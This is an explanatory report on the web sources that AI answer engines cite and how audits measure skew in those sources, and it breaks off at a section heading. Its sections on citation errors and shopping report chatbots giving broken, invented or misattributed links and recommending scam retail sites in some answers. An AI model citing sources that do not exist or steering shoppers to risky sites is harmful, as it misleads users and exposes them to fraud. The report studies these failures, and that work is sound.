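# What Kinds of Web Sources AI Chatbots Cite, and Why It Matters for Their Answers

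## How chatbots come to cite web pages, and what a skewed source pool means

An answer engine is a chatbot or search feature that searches the web and writes an answer with links to web pages. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and the AI Overviews that appear above Google's ordinary results. AI Overviews alone has more than 2 billion users, according to a Google figure cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

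A chatbot's source pool is all the pages it draws on for some set of questions. Most research on the links examines them one at a time, to see whether the page exists and supports the sentence next to it. Researchers can also study the pool as a whole to learn who publishes the pages, what the publishers want, and whether some kinds of site appear more often than they should. A pool can lean heavily towards shops, or towards one political camp, even when every link in it is accurate. Deciding how often a kind of site should appear takes some care, and it helps to know first where the links come from.

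### From a question to a set of links

In May 2026 Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners on its AI search features. Google gives the example of a question about "a lawn that's full of weeds". The model generates several related queries from the question, a technique Google calls query fan-out. These might include "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and a query about prevention. The searches run in parallel and return pages from Google's ordinary search index. The system then reviews the specific information on those pages, writes a response and links to pages that support it.

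Rewriting the question into search queries already affects which pages end up in the pool. The user asked about a lawn, but one of the queries is now about herbicide products, and sellers have a strong incentive to rank high for that phrase. The query about chemical-free methods would probably return different sites. The user doesn't normally see either query.

Other companies describe much the same process. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT sometimes sends rewritten queries to outside search providers, reviews the results and then sends narrower queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8, and ChatGPT may follow a general query with one about a single compound and a conference. If ChatGPT has stored the fact that a user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants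 into a search for vegan ones in that city, so two people who type the same words can get different pools of sources. Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool* describes a similar loop in which the model decides when to search, may search several times, and then gives an answer with cited sources.

Google's developer documentation for Gemini shows how links are attached to text, using the question of who won the 2024 European football championship as an example. The model issues one query and writes two sentences. Each link has a start and end position that ties it to a specific stretch of text. The answer draws on two kinds of publisher. The sentence giving the score of the final links to the news outlet Al Jazeera, and the sentence about Spain's record number of titles links to the site of UEFA, which organises the tournament.

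The pages a search returns (retrieved pages) differ from the pages an answer links to (cited pages). In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) warns against treating the links as a record of the search, because a system can retrieve pages it never cites, write from what the model learned in training, or attach citations after it has settled on an answer. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, says that Google's models identify more supporting pages while they generate a response. Outside researchers therefore usually see only the cited pages, although retrieval largely determines which pages can be cited.

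### Citation errors

A citation error is a link that is invented or broken, names the wrong source, or does not support the statement it accompanies. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test for such errors by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The testers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that led to the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

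The test turned up every kind of error:

- **Invented or broken links.** For Grok 3, then in beta, 154 citations from 200 prompts led to error pages.
- **The wrong source.** DeepSeek misattributed the excerpt 115 times out of 200.
- **A page that does not support the text.** Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage. The page opens and the outlet is right, but a reader who wants to check the passage will not find the article there.

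A fourth pattern, citing republished copies of articles, is harder to classify. Perplexity Pro cited copies of *Texas Tribune* articles in three of ten cases, despite its partnership with the paper. A copy has the article's text, so it would pass a check of whether the source supports the answer. But the link takes the reader to another site, and anyone counting links would credit that site instead of the newspaper.

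These results are old for this field. The testers ran each excerpt only once per tool, and few people use a chatbot to trace a pasted paragraph. Later tests were closer to ordinary use. An October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of chatbots' answers about news, and serious sourcing problems in 31% (summarised in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*). EBU (2025) reported that Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing. It also reported that results had improved somewhat since the BBC's earlier round.

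Better and newer evidence on broken links comes from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), which tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents gave in answer to research questions. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses did not open. Some led to pages that had existed and later disappeared. Others, 3–13% of all addresses, had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of dead links fell to under 1%, which makes them look like a fairly ordinary engineering problem.

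Unsupported statements seem to be a more persistent problem. Xu and colleagues collected AI Overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 individual claims and checked each claim against the text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked adequate support. Most of these were not mentioned on any cited page, while cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims. The true rate of unsupported claims may be as low as 5.3%, because the researchers could not read the social media and video pages that some Overviews cite. These percentages can't be compared with the Tow Center's to show a trend, since the tasks have almost nothing in common.

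### An answer that passes every check

Now suppose the owner of the weedy lawn asks which weed killer is best. The engine names three products and gives six links. All six links work, and the pages contain the claims the answer attributes to them: that one product kills dandelions, another is safe on grass, and a third covers a large garden with one bottle. Two of the pages belong to manufacturers and four to shops that sell the products.

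This answer contains no citation errors, so it would have passed the Tow Center's test, the link checker and the claim-by-claim comparison. But the publishers of all six cited pages earn money if the reader buys. They have little reason to mention it if an independent trial found that a cheaper product works as well, or if mowing higher and reseeding the bare patches would have been enough. Checking an answer's sentences against the pages they link to cannot reveal that a page is missing.

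Research has mostly focused on that kind of check. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reviews the work on citation quality and finds that its central question is whether a response's citations support its claims. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint that existing tests assess the text of the answer but not the web sources themselves. Their test covers 100 queries, 20 of them about shopping, and scores each cited page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including objectivity, transparent ownership and the site's reputation.

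That gets closer to the problem with the lawn answer, because a sales page should lose points for objectivity. But a well-known manufacturer could still score very well on reputation and on ownership, since it is clear who runs the site. More importantly, each page is scored separately, so the average doesn't show that all six pages come from sellers.

A rougher version of the lawn example happens in practice. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, including ones that impersonated real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 9% warned the shopper away. A link checker might well find a working page there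 with the brand's goods on it. The parallel with the lawn example is limited because Podqi's questions asked for shops, so links to sellers were appropriate and the problem was which sellers the chatbots chose.

### Source type, stated purpose and subject domain

In the lawn example, "sellers" describes both what kind of organisation runs the site and what the site is for. It is more useful to record these separately, along with the topic.

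Source type is the kind of publisher or site: a news outlet, government body, university, company, encyclopedia or forum. Stated purpose is what a site says it exists to do, such as inform, teach, sell or campaign. Subject domain is the field that a question or a page belongs to, such as health, politics or shopping. (The word "domain" alone means a web address, as it does in most of the research.)

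A web page's source type, its subject domain, its site's stated purpose and what the page actually does often go together, so people confuse them. A hospital's page on knee replacement shows how they can differ. The source type is a hospital, the subject domain is health, and the site's stated purpose may be to care for patients and inform them. But the page may spend two paragraphs on the operation and the other eight on the hospital's orthopaedic clinic, its surgeons' awards and a button for booking a consultation. Someone who sorts links by source type will file the page with medical institutions, while someone who reads it will probably call it advertising. Both descriptions are correct, and the site's stated purpose does not determine what the page does.

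A company's web page can also be informative even though the company exists to sell. For example, a herbicide maker's page listing ingredients and safety precautions may be the plainest source of information on the product.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, which sells reliability labels for news sites and so has some commercial interest in the result. NewsGuard examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political network. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Because these sites appear to be local news outlets that exist to inform, a source pool full of them would look healthy in any count of news outlets, perhaps healthier than a pool with fewer local papers.

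The subject of a question also does not always determine the kind of source cited. An answer to a health question about sleep, for example, can cite a mattress shop. A pool of sources may therefore be varied in one respect and lopsided in another, and a finding about source types cannot be applied to their purposes without further work. Researchers mostly label sources by type. Żatuchin, for instance, uses categories such as company website, government, academic and review platform, none of which separates a company's sales page from its annual report.

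### Skewed compared with what?

An engine's sources are skewed if they differ systematically from a baseline, meaning the mix of sources with which someone compares them. The difference must show up over many questions, not just in one odd answer. If 60% of an engine's links go to sellers, that figure alone doesn't establish a skew. At least four baselines are possible.

The whole web is a poor baseline for most purposes, though it is the obvious one to start with. Nobody has a full census of it, and nobody wants answers from a random sample of web pages, many of which are spam or long abandoned. Any decent search engine deliberately departs from this baseline.

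Ordinary search results are a far more practical baseline. A researcher can put the same questions to a search engine on the same day and compare the links, which shows how the sources change for people who switch from search to an answer engine. But search results have their own slant. If nine-tenths of the first page is shops and the answer engine cites the same mix, the comparison will show no skew.

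The sources that experts would choose provide a standard of quality. For the lawn, the experts might be turf scientists, who would likely send people to university gardening services and published trials. But asking experts is slow and expensive, and they may disagree or prefer material that an ordinary gardener cannot use.

Another baseline is the set of sources the question calls for. Someone asking where to buy a weed killer needs shops, while someone asking whether it is safe around dogs needs a regulator or a toxicologist, and perhaps the manufacturer's label. This baseline is probably closest to what people have in mind when they complain that an answer's sources are slanted. It is also the hardest to specify, because somebody has to decide which sources suit each question, and reasonable people will differ.

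To see how much the choice matters, suppose that sellers own 60% of the pages an engine cites across several hundred lawn questions. The shares in the middle column are invented.

| Baseline | Sellers' share in the baseline | Verdict on the engine's 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All web pages about lawn weeds | 40% | Leans towards sellers |
| First page of ordinary search results | 70% | Leans away from sellers |
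| Pages that turf scientists would choose | 10% | Leans strongly towards sellers |
| What the questions call for, if they ask how to get rid of weeds | 20% | Leans strongly towards sellers |
| What the questions call for, if they ask where to buy weed killer | 95% | Too few sellers |

Real data can flip in the same way, even within a single row of that table. Xu and colleagues compared the sites that AI Overviews cite with Google's ordinary results for the same searches, using a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters gets 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. Against the full first page of results the Overviews do clearly better, with an average of 0.728 to 0.618. Against only the top three results they do slightly worse, 0.736 to 0.753. (Their own average shifts a little because not every search can enter both comparisons.)

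The fairer comparison depends on how people read a results page. If most people never get past the first few links, the top three better represent what an Overview replaces, and the large advantage disappears. The score also leaves out many of the sites that matter for a question like the lawn owner's. It covers about 60% of the links in the Overviews, and the ones it misses are mainly social platforms and brands' own sites.

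## How the makeup of cited sources is measured

A figure such as "sellers own 60% of the cited pages" comes from an audit. Researchers choose questions, put them to an answer engine, collect the links, work out which site each link leads to, label the sites and count the labels. The same links can give very different percentages depending on what the auditor divides by, and the steps before counting affect the result at least as much.

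### Questions and answers

Auditors can use real users' questions or write their own. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests for shopping advice. They confirmed 2,528 such requests and tested 117 about physical products. The people in those collections lean towards technology, so the questions show how users phrase such requests but not how often they make them.

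The choice of questions can also partly determine the result. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 11,200 question titles from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They wanted to study the risk of companies distorting answers, so they kept only communities on subjects where companies have a motive to do so. This suits their purpose, but the share of company sites in their data is not an estimate for chatbot use in general. They also took exactly 400 questions from each community; otherwise, about 82% of the questions would have come from the programmers' site Stack Overflow.

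Next the auditor needs answers. A chatbot's consumer website shows what users see, but it is awkward to automate. The application programming interface (API), which companies offer to software developers, is easier to use and lets the auditor fix the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put each question to the website first and, within a third of a second of capturing the answer, sent the same question to the API. On average, ChatGPT's website and API had only 12.0% of their cited sites in common, and Gemini's had 14.8%. (The overlap is the number of sites that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either.)

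Part of that gap is ordinary variation. When the researchers repeated a question on the same website a few hours later, the overlap was still only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. Three requests to ChatGPT's website turned up an average of 5.56 sites per question, compared with 2.65 for one request, so an audit with one request per question would find less than half as many sites as an audit with three.

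The websites and APIs also differed in the kinds of sites they cited. ChatGPT's API linked more often to manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus, while its website linked more often to technology magazines. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube for a given question, and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit. The websites and APIs may have used different models, so we can't tell whether the API itself changes the sources. Still, these differences are a good reason not to treat an API audit, such as the one by Seo and colleagues, as a description of what consumers see.

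### From links to sites

The auditor has to decide which links to extract. Google's AI Overviews put some links in the text and a longer list in a side panel. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' data, the panel held an average of 5.79 sites and the text 4.92. The difference is much larger for ChatGPT, whose API also reports the pages it retrieved, with an average of 37.38 pages retrieved per answer and 3.22 cited. An audit can describe either set, but mixing them makes comparisons between models unreliable. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) counted every retrieved page as a source, except for GPT, where the researchers could only get the cited pages. Any difference between GPT and the other models in that study could come partly from this mismatch.

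Some citation links don't show the address of the cited page. Gemini's API, for example, can return a Google address that redirects to the real page, so the auditor has to follow the link or find the destination in the accompanying data.

Auditors then usually shorten each address to its registrable domain, the part that an organisation registers. The English and Lithuanian Wikipedias, at en.wikipedia.org and lt.wikipedia.org, both become wikipedia.org, which helps when counting citations to Wikipedia as a whole. But shortening can also combine different kinds of sources. An article in PubMed Central, the archive of biomedical papers at pmc.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, becomes nih.gov and is counted with pages that the US National Institutes of Health writes itself. If one publisher owns several domains, they still count as separate sites.

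Shortening also doesn't remove addresses that aren't publishers. *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs*, a ranking by the web analytics company Similarweb, lists media-amazon.com and squarespace-cdn.com among ChatGPT's top 20 sources. These addresses store images and other files for web pages.

If the labels depend on a page's content, the auditor must also download the page. Seo and colleagues downloaded 58.3% of the unique addresses in their data. Forums block automated visitors more often than other sites do, so the share of forums and question-and-answer sites fell from 16.6% before the download to 8.6% after it. The chatbots had still cited the missing pages, so the audit undercounted these sites.

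### Labelling the sites

Auditors classify sites by type in five main ways: they check the ending of a site's address, look the site up in a curated list, buy its category from a commercial provider, ask a language model, or have people look at it. Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Web Measurements*, measured the accuracy of several of these methods for studies of web security and privacy. The table adds results from the two audits that checked their labels.

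| Method | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Country endings such as .de | Bozzolan and colleagues, 200 sites | Right country for 96% |
| Published list of government sites | Bozzolan and colleagues, 200 sites | 92% were government sites |
| Language model: government or not? | Bozzolan and colleagues, 3,166 sites | 96% correct |
| Language model: 13 general categories | Bozzolan and colleagues, 3,785 sites | 0.65 overlap with reference labels |
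| Homepage2Vec, a classifier built for those categories | Bozzolan and colleagues | 0.60 overlap with reference labels |
| Language model using Cloudflare's commercial categories | *Web search in Latin America*, 250 sites | 89% agreement with Cloudflare |
| Language model: five labels, including type and purpose | Seo and colleagues, 200 examples per label | κ of 0.79 to 0.88 against people |
| Hand coding by three people | Seo and colleagues, same examples | α of 0.81 or more |

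Kappa (κ) and alpha (α) measure agreement, corrected for chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Classifying sources by address ending works well when the ending is informative, but it usually isn't. German government sites use the ordinary .de ending, and the Louisiana Egg Commission, part of a state agriculture department, is at laeggs.com. According to Profound (2025), a company that sells tracking of AI citations, 80% of ChatGPT's citations go to .com addresses, which include newspapers, shops and Reddit. Even .gov can mislead someone who wants to know who wrote a page. Most of the AI-generated text that *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found on cited "government websites" came from PubMed Central, whose articles are research papers, and one other address.

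Curated lists are more precise, but they leave gaps. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) matched cited sites against a list of over 23,000 news organisations, used text patterns such as .gov and .edu to identify other types, and labelled the rest "other". A small local paper missing from the list would end up there. Such gaps can be large. Volunteer editors of the web directory Curlie had given 836 category labels to a sample of 807 sites, while paid workers who looked at the same sites gave them 2,088.

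Commercial categories come from companies such as Cloudflare, which sort websites at scale. For *Web search in Latin America*, buying labels for 5,767 sites would have cost over $5,000, so the researchers had a language model read the start of each home page and assign one of Cloudflare's categories. The 89% in the table measures agreement with Cloudflare, not how often Cloudflare is right. Bozzolan and colleagues found no dataset good enough to be an accepted standard for checking general website categories.

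Language models classify websites very well when the question is narrow and much less well when it is broad. Whether a site belongs to a government usually has a clear answer, but a sports magazine is both news and sport, and a model that picks only one loses marks. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the reference labels. Letting the best model visit the sites raised its overlap score from 0.51 to 0.65, so auditors who give a model only a site's address probably lose some accuracy.

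Even if every source is classified correctly, the results depend on the categories used. The instructions in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) define "media" to include newspapers, television, internet news and Reddit, so a model that follows them will count a Reddit thread as media. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) sorted its sites twice, first with Google's 26 content categories and then with ten categories created for the study. Google's categories are mostly subjects, while the study's own, such as "Encyclopedia" and "Science Publisher", are closer to source types.

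Hand coding is the standard for judging the other methods, but human coders also disagree. Three annotators on Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' team judged whether users' questions asked for commercial advice. They were unanimous on 89.3% of a shared set, but their α, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.65. Nearly all the questions asked for such advice, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance. The 89% agreement with Cloudflare calls for the same caution because it has no such correction. Hand coding is also slow, but an auditor can cover many of the citations by starting with the most-cited sites. For *Web search in Latin America*, researchers classified 500 news sites by country by hand, and these sites accounted for 84.3% of the news citations in the initial data.

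### Coding what a source is for

A source's purpose is harder to label than its type. An auditor can judge purpose by what the site says about itself, what the cited page does, or how the publisher makes money, and these may lead to different labels.

Coders can label the same page differently without any of them making a mistake, because they may use different criteria. For example, a product-review site might publish an article on the best weed killers. A coder who relies on the site's "About us" page, which promises independent tests that help readers choose, would label the article "inform". A coder who looks at the page's function might label it "compare" or "promote", because it ranks five products and has a button under each that leads to a shop. A coder who looks at how the publisher makes money would label it "sell", because the publisher receives a commission on each sale.

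Sites' descriptions of themselves are the easiest evidence to collect, but publishers write them, and they describe a whole site rather than a single page. Anyone relying on them would easily mistake the partisan sites that look like local newspapers for real ones.

An auditor who codes pages by function needs categories that separate function from topic. Researchers who select training text for language models have built such categories. *Organize the Web* (2025) has 24 categories for topic and 24 for format, which covers style, intent and venue. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) also labels topic and format separately, along with complexity and quality. Peec AI, which tracks brands in AI answers, gives every source one label for the site (such as corporate, editorial or institutional) and one for the page (such as product page, how-to guide or list article). With a scheme like this, an auditor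 can label a hospital's advertisement for knee surgery differently from its medical advice.

Seo and colleagues code purpose more directly. They use a language model to classify each cited page by whether its author mainly wants to promote, inform, instruct, report, discuss or give an opinion. The model's labels agreed well with those of human coders (κ of 0.86). But the model and the coders relied on the same clues in the text, so high agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes. If a company skilfully hides an advertisement inside a neutral-sounding article, both will probably label it "inform".

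Financial interest can reveal that case, but evidence of it is mostly outside the page. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* gives its model the registration record for each web address, which may name the owner but won't list the owner's sponsors or commissions. To find those, an auditor has to read disclosures and company reports, which is hardly possible for thousands of sites.

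Librarians have long taught students to combine these kinds of evidence. The CRAAP test, a checklist from California State University, Chico, covers a source's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Under purpose, students ask whether the information is meant to inform, teach, sell, entertain or persuade, and whether its authors are open about their intentions. Seo and colleagues used the test as one basis for scoring how well a type of source suits a subject. The test works for a student with five sources and time to think, but it doesn't supply a rule for the review site, where the evidence conflicts.

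The definition of "commercial" can change a result a lot. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' data on AI Overviews, retailers and marketplaces made up 17.8% of the cited sites, manufacturers and brands 16.1%, and editorial and product-review sites 25.4%. A language model assigned these types, which were only spot-checked, and the researchers call them exploratory. The commercial share is 34% if it covers only companies that sell or make the products, but 59% if it also includes every editorial and review site because they may earn money from the reader's purchase.

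### Shares, ratios and differences

Suppose an audit has collected $N$ citations, and $n_k$ of them lead to sites of type $k$. The share of that type is

$$s_k = \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

If $b_k$ is the type's share in the baseline, the ratio

$$R_k = \frac{s_k}{b_k}$$

is above 1 when the engine cites the type more than the baseline does. Ratios can make small changes look dramatic. A type that rises from 0.1% to 0.4% of citations has a ratio of 4, although only three links in a thousand have moved.

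To compare two whole mixes, add up the absolute differences for all types and halve the sum:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |s_k - b_k|.$$

The sum of the differences is halved because moving a link from one type to another changes both shares, so the full sum counts that link twice. Suppose an engine's links on lawn care are 60% sellers, 20% forums, 15% news and 5% institutions, and ordinary search gives 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The differences are 10, 10, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 30, so $D$ is 15%. This means 15% of the engine's links would have to change type to match the mix in ordinary search. Merging categories can never increase $D$ and often shrinks it, so two very different mixes can look alike in an audit with a huge "other" category.

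All of this assumes that every citation counts equally. Consider ten answers. One cites 20 commercial pages, and each of the other nine cites two institutional pages. The commercial share is 20 out of 38 citations, or 53%. The alternative is to work out the share within each answer first and then take the average:

$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{n_{ka}}{n_a},$$

where $A$ is the number of answers with links, $n_a$ is the number of links in answer $a$, and $n_{ka}$ is how many of them lead to type $k$. One answer scores 100% and nine score zero, so the commercial share is now 10%.

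A third method counts each site once per answer, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do for source types. If all 20 commercial pages are on one shop's site, the commercial share is then 1 out of 19, or 5%, assuming the two institutional pages in each answer come from different sites. The average over answers is usually better for describing what a typical user sees, while the share of all citations is more useful to a publisher who wants to know where the links go.

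Concentration, the extent to which a few sites take most of the citations, needs other measures. The Gini index describes how unequally citations fall across sites. If $m$ sites receive $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_m$ citations, it is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{m} i\,x_i}{m\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i} - \frac{m+1}{m}.$$

It is 0 if all sites get the same number and approaches 1 if one of very many sites gets everything. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares of the individual sites:

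$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

This equals the chance that two citations, drawn at random with replacement, lead to the same site.

A set of citations can have a high Gini index and a low Herfindahl index, because a few thousand sites can collect far more links than hundreds of thousands of others without any one site receiving a large share. Profound analysed about 730,000 real ChatGPT conversations with citations from late 2025 and reported a Gini index of 0.8, which is high. Yet the ten most-cited sites received only 12% of the citations, and the shares it published imply a Herfindahl index below 0.01. Neither index depends on what the sites are. If a thousand shops get one citation each, $G$ is 0 and $H$ is 0.001, and neither value shows that every cited site is commercial.

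### Żatuchin's audit of sources about brands

Żatuchin's 2026 audit of 167,551 citations in AI answers about 128 brands is useful because its latest version describes what went wrong. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, which supplied the data and develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

The main part of the data has 131,514 citations from Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI systems, in 12 languages and about 66 brands. A second part has 35,880 citations about brands in the Polish data. The third part, from central and eastern Europe, has 4,001 records, of which only 157 contain a link. Most of the others show that a keyword search found a source's name in the answer, so Żatuchin leaves them out of the site counts.

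An automatic classifier gave each link in the main part one of ten labels. The last column below, calculated from Żatuchin's counts, shows how large each type's share would be if every link labeled "other web" belonged to that type and all the other labels were right.

| Label | Citations | Share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other web | 101,285 | 77.0% | |
| Company website | 21,626 | 16.4% | 93.5% |
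| Wikipedia | 5,192 | 3.9% | 81.0% |
| Industry report | 1,301 | 1.0% | 78.0% |
| Top-tier news | 907 | 0.7% | 77.7% |
| Social media | 563 | 0.4% | 77.4% |
| Review platform | 394 | 0.3% | 77.3% |
| Government | 192 | 0.1% | 77.2% |
| Financial directory | 38 | <0.1% | 77.0% |
| Academic | 16 | <0.1% | 77.0% |

This table is not evidence that chatbots almost never cite news about brands, because 77% of the citations are unclassified, meaning they have no informative label, and Żatuchin notes that they may include news sites. News could account for anything from 0.7% to 77.7% of the links. The true share can't be near the top of that range, because the unclassified group clearly contains other things, but the data don't narrow it further. They also don't establish that these systems cite news more often than government sites.

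Some links were unlabelled because of a technical fault. For 23,027 links, nearly all of Gemini's, the recorded address was that of Google's forwarding host, vertexaisearch.cloud.google.com, instead of the cited site's. If counted as a publisher, that host would have accounted for 17.5% of all citations and ranked far above Wikipedia. Żatuchin recovered the real sites from each citation's title field, without visiting the links.

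The labels did not reflect this repair. A later correction raised the number of Gemini's 23,032 links labeled "company website" from 1 to 1,477. The original count would have suggested that Gemini ignores companies' own sites. The classifier also seems to have missed all of Gemini's links to Wikipedia. Counting by site gives 5,800 Wikipedia citations, 608 more than counting by label, and Gemini's reported Wikipedia share also works out to 608 citations. Gemini's links explain only part of the unclassified share, however. Even if all but one of them were in "other web", about 72% of the links from the other two systems were also in that category.

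An earlier version of the paper also reported that 14.3% of citations went to sites the brands owned and 85.7% to other sites. Żatuchin has withdrawn that split. It was based on a rule that matched brand names and their variants in web addresses. The public data doesn't include the list of variants, and nobody has reproduced the result. The method was also weak because a fan site or a dealer can have a brand's name in its address, while a subsidiary may not.

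The replacement figures are 17.6% for sites "associated" with a brand, which can include dealers and sister companies, and 82.4% for everything else. Żatuchin warns against calling the 82.4% earned media, marketers' term for unpaid coverage by others, because it contains whatever the classifier did not match to a brand. No one has checked a sample of the labels by hand.

The 17.6% figure also depends on how the systems are weighted. Perplexity supplied 69% of the links, and 20.7% of its links went to brand-associated sites, compared with 16.2% for OpenAI and 6.4% for Gemini. If each system counts equally, the average is 14.4%.

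The results about individual sites are more reliable, but they also depend on what is counted as one unit. Wikipedia is the most-cited domain in every one of the 12 languages except Lithuanian, where vz.lt leads, but that domain combines a business newspaper with the separate service at rekvizitai.vz.lt. In the Polish data, four recruitment sites together received 637 citations and Polish Wikipedia received 297. Żatuchin points out that this compares four sites with one, and that the idea for the comparison came from the results.

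### Why Reddit gets 40% in one ranking and 12% in another

A 2025 chart based on data from Semrush, a marketing software company, gave Reddit a "citation frequency" of 40.1%. This is probably the percentage of answers that link to Reddit. Databoks reported it as a share of total citations, which can't be right because the percentages for all 20 sites, listed in Voronoi's *Ranked*, add up to about 274%. Percentages of answers can add up to more than 100% because one answer can link to Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube together.

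*How Google's AI Mode Compares to Traditional Search and Other LLMs* (Yudina and Harsel, 2025) appears to be the study behind the chart. It ran 5,000 search keywords through four AI systems and collected over 150,000 citations. That gives at most 20,000 answers. If 40.1% of them had one Reddit link each, Reddit would have received about 8,000 citations, or roughly 5% of the total. Answers with several Reddit links would raise that number, and keywords that produced no AI answer would lower it.

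Unlike the 40% figure, Similarweb's 12.0% for early 2026 is a share of ChatGPT's citations, so the gap between them is not evidence that Reddit's share fell.

Other published figures use different denominators. Lindley (2025), in *How AI Search Really Works*, reports for Semrush that Reddit appears in "176.89%" of ChatGPT's finance queries. This is the number of Reddit citations per 100 prompts, which can exceed 100 because one answer may cite several threads. Lindley also uses it to claim that Reddit outranks financial experts "176% of the time", which is impossible.

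| Reddit's figure | Source | System and period | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.1% | Voronoi, from Semrush | Four systems, June 2025 | Probably answers |
| 1.8% | Profound | ChatGPT, August 2024 to June 2025 | All citations |
| 11.3% | Profound | ChatGPT, August 2024 to June 2025 | Citations to the ten most-cited sites |
| 176.9% | Lindley | ChatGPT on finance, 2025 | Reddit citations per 100 prompts |
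| 3% | Profound | ChatGPT, October to December 2025 | All citations |
| 13% | Profound | ChatGPT, October to December 2025 | Conversations with citations |
| 12.0% | Similarweb | ChatGPT, January to February 2026 | All citations |

A site's share of the citations that go to the top ten sites is especially easy to misread. In Profound's 2025 data, Reddit received 6.6% of all Perplexity's citations but 46.7% of those that went to the ten most-cited sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* gave the 46.7% without that qualification, so Reddit seemed to supply nearly half of everything Perplexity cites. Law (2026) still uses this kind of share in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Gemini (November 2026)*, which ranks sites by their share of the citations that go to the top sources.

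Profound's 3% and Similarweb's 12% in the table are both shares of ChatGPT's citations, from periods only weeks apart, so different denominators don't explain the gap. The most obvious difference is that Profound used real conversations, while Similarweb used a set of prompts that it monitors. Similarweb's own numbers also don't quite match. Its article mentions nearly 600,000 citations for ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode combined, but its counts and percentages imply about 900,000 for ChatGPT alone.

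The makeup of cited sources also undergoes real changes over time. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025), a weekly study of 230,000 prompts, found that the share of ChatGPT responses citing Reddit fell from nearly 60% in early August 2025 to around 10% by mid-September. Profound's figures, reported in Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025), show Reddit falling from 1.8% of ChatGPT's citations in June to 1.2% in the month to mid-October. Profound's figures could be lower because they are shares of citations rather than responses, but that probably doesn't explain why they fell by only a third while Semrush's fell by five-sixths. The two companies may have used prompts on quite different topics.

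Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell again a year later. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that the tracking company Promptwatch saw it drop from an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT Search citations in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August. The denominator stayed the same this time, so the change is easier to interpret, although a fault in the data collection could also cause such a sudden drop.

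## What the cited pages are for

Counts of source types don't measure how many cited pages exist to inform and how many to sell or persuade. Most of the available figures come from marketers, who sort pages by who controls them.

### Owned, earned and paid media

A brand's owned media are the pages it publishes itself, such as product pages and a company blog. Paid media are advertisements and sponsored articles. Earned media are pages that other people publish about the brand without taking its money, such as a newspaper review or a customer's forum post.

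The scheme always classifies pages from one brand's point of view. A marketing department can use it to see which pages it can edit, where it can buy coverage and where it has to earn it. The categories don't show whether a publisher wants something from the reader.

A software company might publish "The ten best payroll systems" and put its own system first. The page is earned media for the nine rivals on the list, since none of them wrote it or paid for it, but it is a sales pitch to the reader. Similarly, nobody paid for a consulting firm's free report on AI in banking, but the firm hopes that banks will read it and hire the firm.

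### Muck Rack's 84%

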